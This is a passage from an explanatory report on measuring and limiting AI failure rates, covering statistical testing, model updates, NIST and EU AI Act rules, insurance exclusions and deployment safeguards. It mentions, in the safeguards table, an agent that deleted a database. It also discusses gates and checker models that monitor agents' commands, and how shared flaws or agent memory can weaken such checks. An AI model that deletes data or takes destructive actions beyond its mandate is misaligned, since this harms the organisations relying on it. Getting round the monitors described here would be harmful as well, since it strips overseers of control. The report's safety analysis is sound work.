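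The trials must also be independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that the steps of an agent's run are not, because each depends on the text before it. A tester can partly avoid this problem by counting whole runs instead of steps, but whole runs may also fail together. If the 30,000 notes are ten near-copies each of 3,000 different consultations, and the copies succeed or fail together, the test only supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

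Published certification methods deal with much higher failure rates. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an agent's answers repeatedly, compares them with a set of known answers, and computes a reliability level for each combination of agent and task. Across five benchmarks and five models, the levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. These levels are useful for deciding whether an agent is good enough to draft replies to customers, but even the highest allows about 3 failures in 100.

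A supplier's claim can also be true but not very reassuring. At a rate of 1 dangerous error per 10,000 notes, a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month has a 63% chance of at least one such error each month.

### When the model or its users change

The rule of three applies only to the system and the kind of cases that the tester sampled. Suppose 99% of questions to a chatbot are routine, with a serious error in 1 of 20,000 answers, and 1% are unusual, with a serious error in 1 of 200. Overall, about 1 answer in 10,000 contains a serious error. The company then opens the chatbot to a new group of customers, and the share of unusual questions rises to 10%. The overall error rate becomes about 1 in 1,800, although the model has not changed.

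A test on questions the developer wrote has the same weakness from the start, because the mix of questions may differ from what users ask. The 30,000 cases should therefore come from real use, but real use exposes people to the errors that the test is meant to rule out. One solution is to run the system alongside the existing process for a while and have staff compare the results but act only on those from the existing process.

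Updating a model changes its error rates. Developers replace models every few months, and a new version may fail on questions that the old one got right. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine how much an organisation can still conclude from its existing logs after such a change. Their method assumes that everything else stays the same. That assumption fails if there is an undeclared change to a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind a fixed product name, and a customer may not hear about it.

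Zhao and colleagues show that evidence gathered before a system changes can still be partly useful afterwards. In their experiment, a second model scored the risk of each command an agent proposed, and a gate could refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. The existing log of 7,200 runs came from an agent that had never had a command refused, so it couldn't settle whether either of two proposed gates was acceptable. The researchers restored the system to each point where a gate would have refused a command and reran only those cases. This led to the same two decisions as a live test, with about half as many calls to the agent. The method works when an organisation has saved the system states it needs, so it has to plan for this before the change.

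Giving an agent a memory could undermine a test result that was sound when the testers obtained it, even if the model itself doesn't change. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous four-stage task. Suppose the agent fails ten out of ten attempts at each stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, as a memory could allow, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

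### What the governing documents require

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists confabulation as the second of 12 risks. Automation bias and other problems in how people work with AI have a separate entry, so the false statement and the reader's misplaced trust count as different risks. NIST suggests that organisations avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests, check sources and citations before and during use, and record risks they can't measure. It says the scale of harm from confabulation is hard to estimate because people use these systems in so many ways. The profile sets no maximum error rate and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

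The profile is voluntary, and its parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is under revision. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Its guidance still relies on human review. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that a draft from August 2026 tells organisations to have qualified people review AI output before using it in decisions. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors, though they catch some.

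*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, concludes that AI systems have become more reliable but that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains need. Leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about agents than chatbots because people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's error does damage. Several agents built on the same model may also fail together, although evidence of this from deployed systems is limited.

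That review dates from February 2026, when agents could reliably finish only some half-hour programming tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the ShellBench results show that even the best are still inconsistent on everyday tasks. The conclusion about critical domains therefore probably still holds. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify a number. Technical standards are supposed to make such duties concrete, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 mainly because the standards were late.

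Under the new dates given by the law firm Cooley, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as medical devices, and from 2 August 2030 to systems for public authorities. So in December 2026, no provider has to meet the accuracy duty. A general chatbot that drafts a lawyer's brief isn't on Cooley's list of high-risk uses. Since August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but that doesn't help users recognise a wrong answer.

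Under the Act, a provider that lawfully sold a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. If the design changes significantly, the provider must meet all the new duties. It is not yet clear how often a routine model update will count as a significant change.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, but not for how often a model states falsehoods or fails silently. A single threshold for these failures would be hard to choose, because a rate that is fine for suggesting birthday presents could be disastrous in a pharmacy, and the developer of a general model doesn't know which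 a customer will build. Whoever deploys the model therefore has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

That organisation may also find that its insurance doesn't cover the result. The Insurance Services Office, part of Verisk, writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes an optional form from January 2026 that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Personal and advertising injury normally includes defamation, so a company with this exclusion might have to pay for its defence if its chatbot accused a real person of embezzlement.

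It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusion. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusion forms, but a Verisk executive who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Other policies may still pay for AI losses. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers used to cover these losses without mentioning them, for example under policies for software errors, and now more often exclude them explicitly. Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property insurance may cover some business interruptions when an AI system fails.

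Insurers have as little evidence as everyone else. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* argues that a general-purpose agent is not insurable as such, because the same model can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another. An insurer could price coverage for a narrow, monitored role with a history of comparable cases, such as issuing small refunds for one airline.

### Ways to deploy despite the failures

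A deployer can reduce the number of errors, catch more of them or limit what each can do. The table compares five common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with source links | Search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in HalluHard, from about 60% to 30% | Up-to-date documents and readers' time | Real sources that don't support the claim |
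| Abstention below a confidence threshold | As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, one small model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81% | The model declined 49% of questions instead of 19% | Errors made with high confidence |
| External checker | One unusual test input cut the share of wrong repairs accepted from 41.0% to 6.5% | Building and maintaining the checker | Anything the checker doesn't cover |
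| Reversible actions and staged permissions | Replit's rollback restored a database that its agent had deleted | Slower work, backups and approvals | Errors that surface too late, and information already sent |
| Only tasks that are cheap to verify | Proof checkers confirmed AI solutions to famous open problems | Giving up other uses | Parts of the task that the check leaves out |

Source links work only if someone follows them, and many readers don't. A link to the exact paragraph helps more than a link to a long judgment, because the reader can check the claim in a minute. This safeguard suits research by people who know the field, but it works less well for an agent, which may act before anyone reads the links.

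Abstention lowers the error rate only if the system tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a developer has it withhold the 200 it is least confident about. If 60 of the errors are among those 200, the other 800 answers contain 40 errors, a rate of 5%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, only about 20 errors are among the 200, and the rate stays at 10%. Either way, people must handle the 200 withheld cases, and in the better scenario the model had 140 of them right.

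Rabanser and colleagues recommend measuring how a system's error rate falls as it answers fewer questions. They argue that this test would have shown that Air Canada's chatbot couldn't recognise when to hand a question to a person. A developer can then decide how confident the system must be before it answers, based on how serious a mistake would be, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The threshold would be higher for refund policies than for restaurant tips.

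An external checker gives the strongest protection where one exists. A database lookup, for example, can catch an invented booking number every time, however fluent the message around it. The most common mistake is to count a second language model as an external checker. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* warns that a single flaw in a model may defeat every layer of protection that relies on it. Models from different companies also share many errors, so a deployer should test how often the checker and the model are wrong on the same cases.

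Being able to undo an agent's actions helps even with errors that nobody predicted. Bengio and colleagues suggest trying a system in a limited, isolated environment before deploying it widely. An organisation can then extend the agent's permissions in stages, for example by letting it only read records at first, then draft actions for a person to approve, then act alone up to a limit.

The rule of three gives a rough guide to that limit. After 300 approved refunds without an error, the error rate is probably no higher than 1%. If each refund is at most $50, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per refund, which many companies would accept. For refunds of $5,000, the same error rate would mean an expected loss of up to $50 each. The record may not apply to large refunds, because they tend to be more complicated. The company needs a separate record for each stage.

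Deployers also need logs that record when harm occurred. If a log records only "harm: yes", they can't tell from it whether stopping the agent earlier would have helped. Zhao and colleagues found that when a log didn't show whether harm came before or after a proposed stopping point, the upper bound on harm rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

Restricting a model to work that people can check quickly is often the simplest option. If a person needs d minutes to do a task and c minutes to check the model's version, and redoes the task in the fraction e of cases where the model is wrong, using the model takes c + e × d minutes on average. For a one-hour task with a 10% error rate, a 10-minute check brings the total to 16 minutes and saves 44. A 50-minute check, which a legal argument might need because someone has to read every case, brings the total to 56 minutes and saves 4. These figures assume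 that the check finds every error, and if it misses a few, saving 4 minutes is not worth the risk.

Deployers can also restrict how people use a system. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with a chatbot whose behaviour got worse as conversations went on. Such a limit also prevents long conversations that would have gone well.

None of the five safeguards is enough for every use, but they work well together because they fail for different reasons. An airline's refund agent could look up the policy, pass unclear cases to staff, compare the amount with the booking database and hold each payment for a day. A refund based on an invented policy would then go out only if the lookup, the database check and anyone who reviewed the payment during the hold all failed to catch it. A false promise would still reach the customer, because the customer reads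 the agent's message at once.

### How good is good enough

People who favour wider use argue that models should be compared with humans, who also misdiagnose patients, misread legal cases and enter wrong numbers. If a model makes fewer or milder errors on average, not using it causes harm that nobody counts, because the patients it would have helped never learn of it. NIST also warns that experts can be unnecessarily averse to AI and miss its benefits. In the dermatology experiment, physicians abandoned some right answers after seeing the model's advice, but a clinic that rejected the model for that reason would give up a net gain of 87 right answers.

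Others argue that outperforming professionals on average isn't enough for high-stakes work. Bengio and colleagues accept that professionals make mistakes, but say AI failures raise distinct concerns because they are new, hard to predict and potentially large in scale, and because users tend to trust confident answers. A hospital knows roughly what a junior doctor finds difficult and can assign cases accordingly. A model may handle a rare disease well and then get a simple dose wrong, so the hospital can't plan around its weaknesses in the same way.

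Using one model at many sites changes the pattern of harm even when the average number of mistakes is the same. If 1,000 clinics face the same unusual case, and each relies on its own doctor with a 1% chance of getting it wrong, about 10 clinics will make the mistake, and the others may notice and warn them. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer, the expected number of mistakes is still 10, but either every clinic makes the mistake or none does. If every clinic makes it, none can warn the others.

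The two sides can share the same aim, since a proper average already includes rare disasters. They disagree mostly about what to do when there isn't enough evidence to estimate how common those disasters are. The average is a sensible standard for drafting emails or building a software prototype, because someone can correct a bad result and people can learn most of what matters by checking a few hundred cases. It is a poor standard for prescribing drugs without supervision, because a few hundred cases can't rule out a fatal error in 1 prescription per 1,000, and the people who bear that risk usually haven't chosen it.

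The higher bar should allow some errors, since every doctor makes them, and it should apply to people as well as models. Organisations often don't know how frequently their own staff make severe mistakes. Where the alternative is no doctor, a model that is worse than a specialist may still save lives. A fair test would give people and the model the same cases, count severe errors separately, and include the errors they make when working together.

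Even a fair test has limits in the most dangerous work. A hospital that checks 300 cases a week needs almost two years to check 30,000, and by then its supplier will probably have replaced the model several times. For very rare and severe errors, the hospital will have to rely less on a measured error rate and more on limiting what the system can do before a person or another checker confirms the result.
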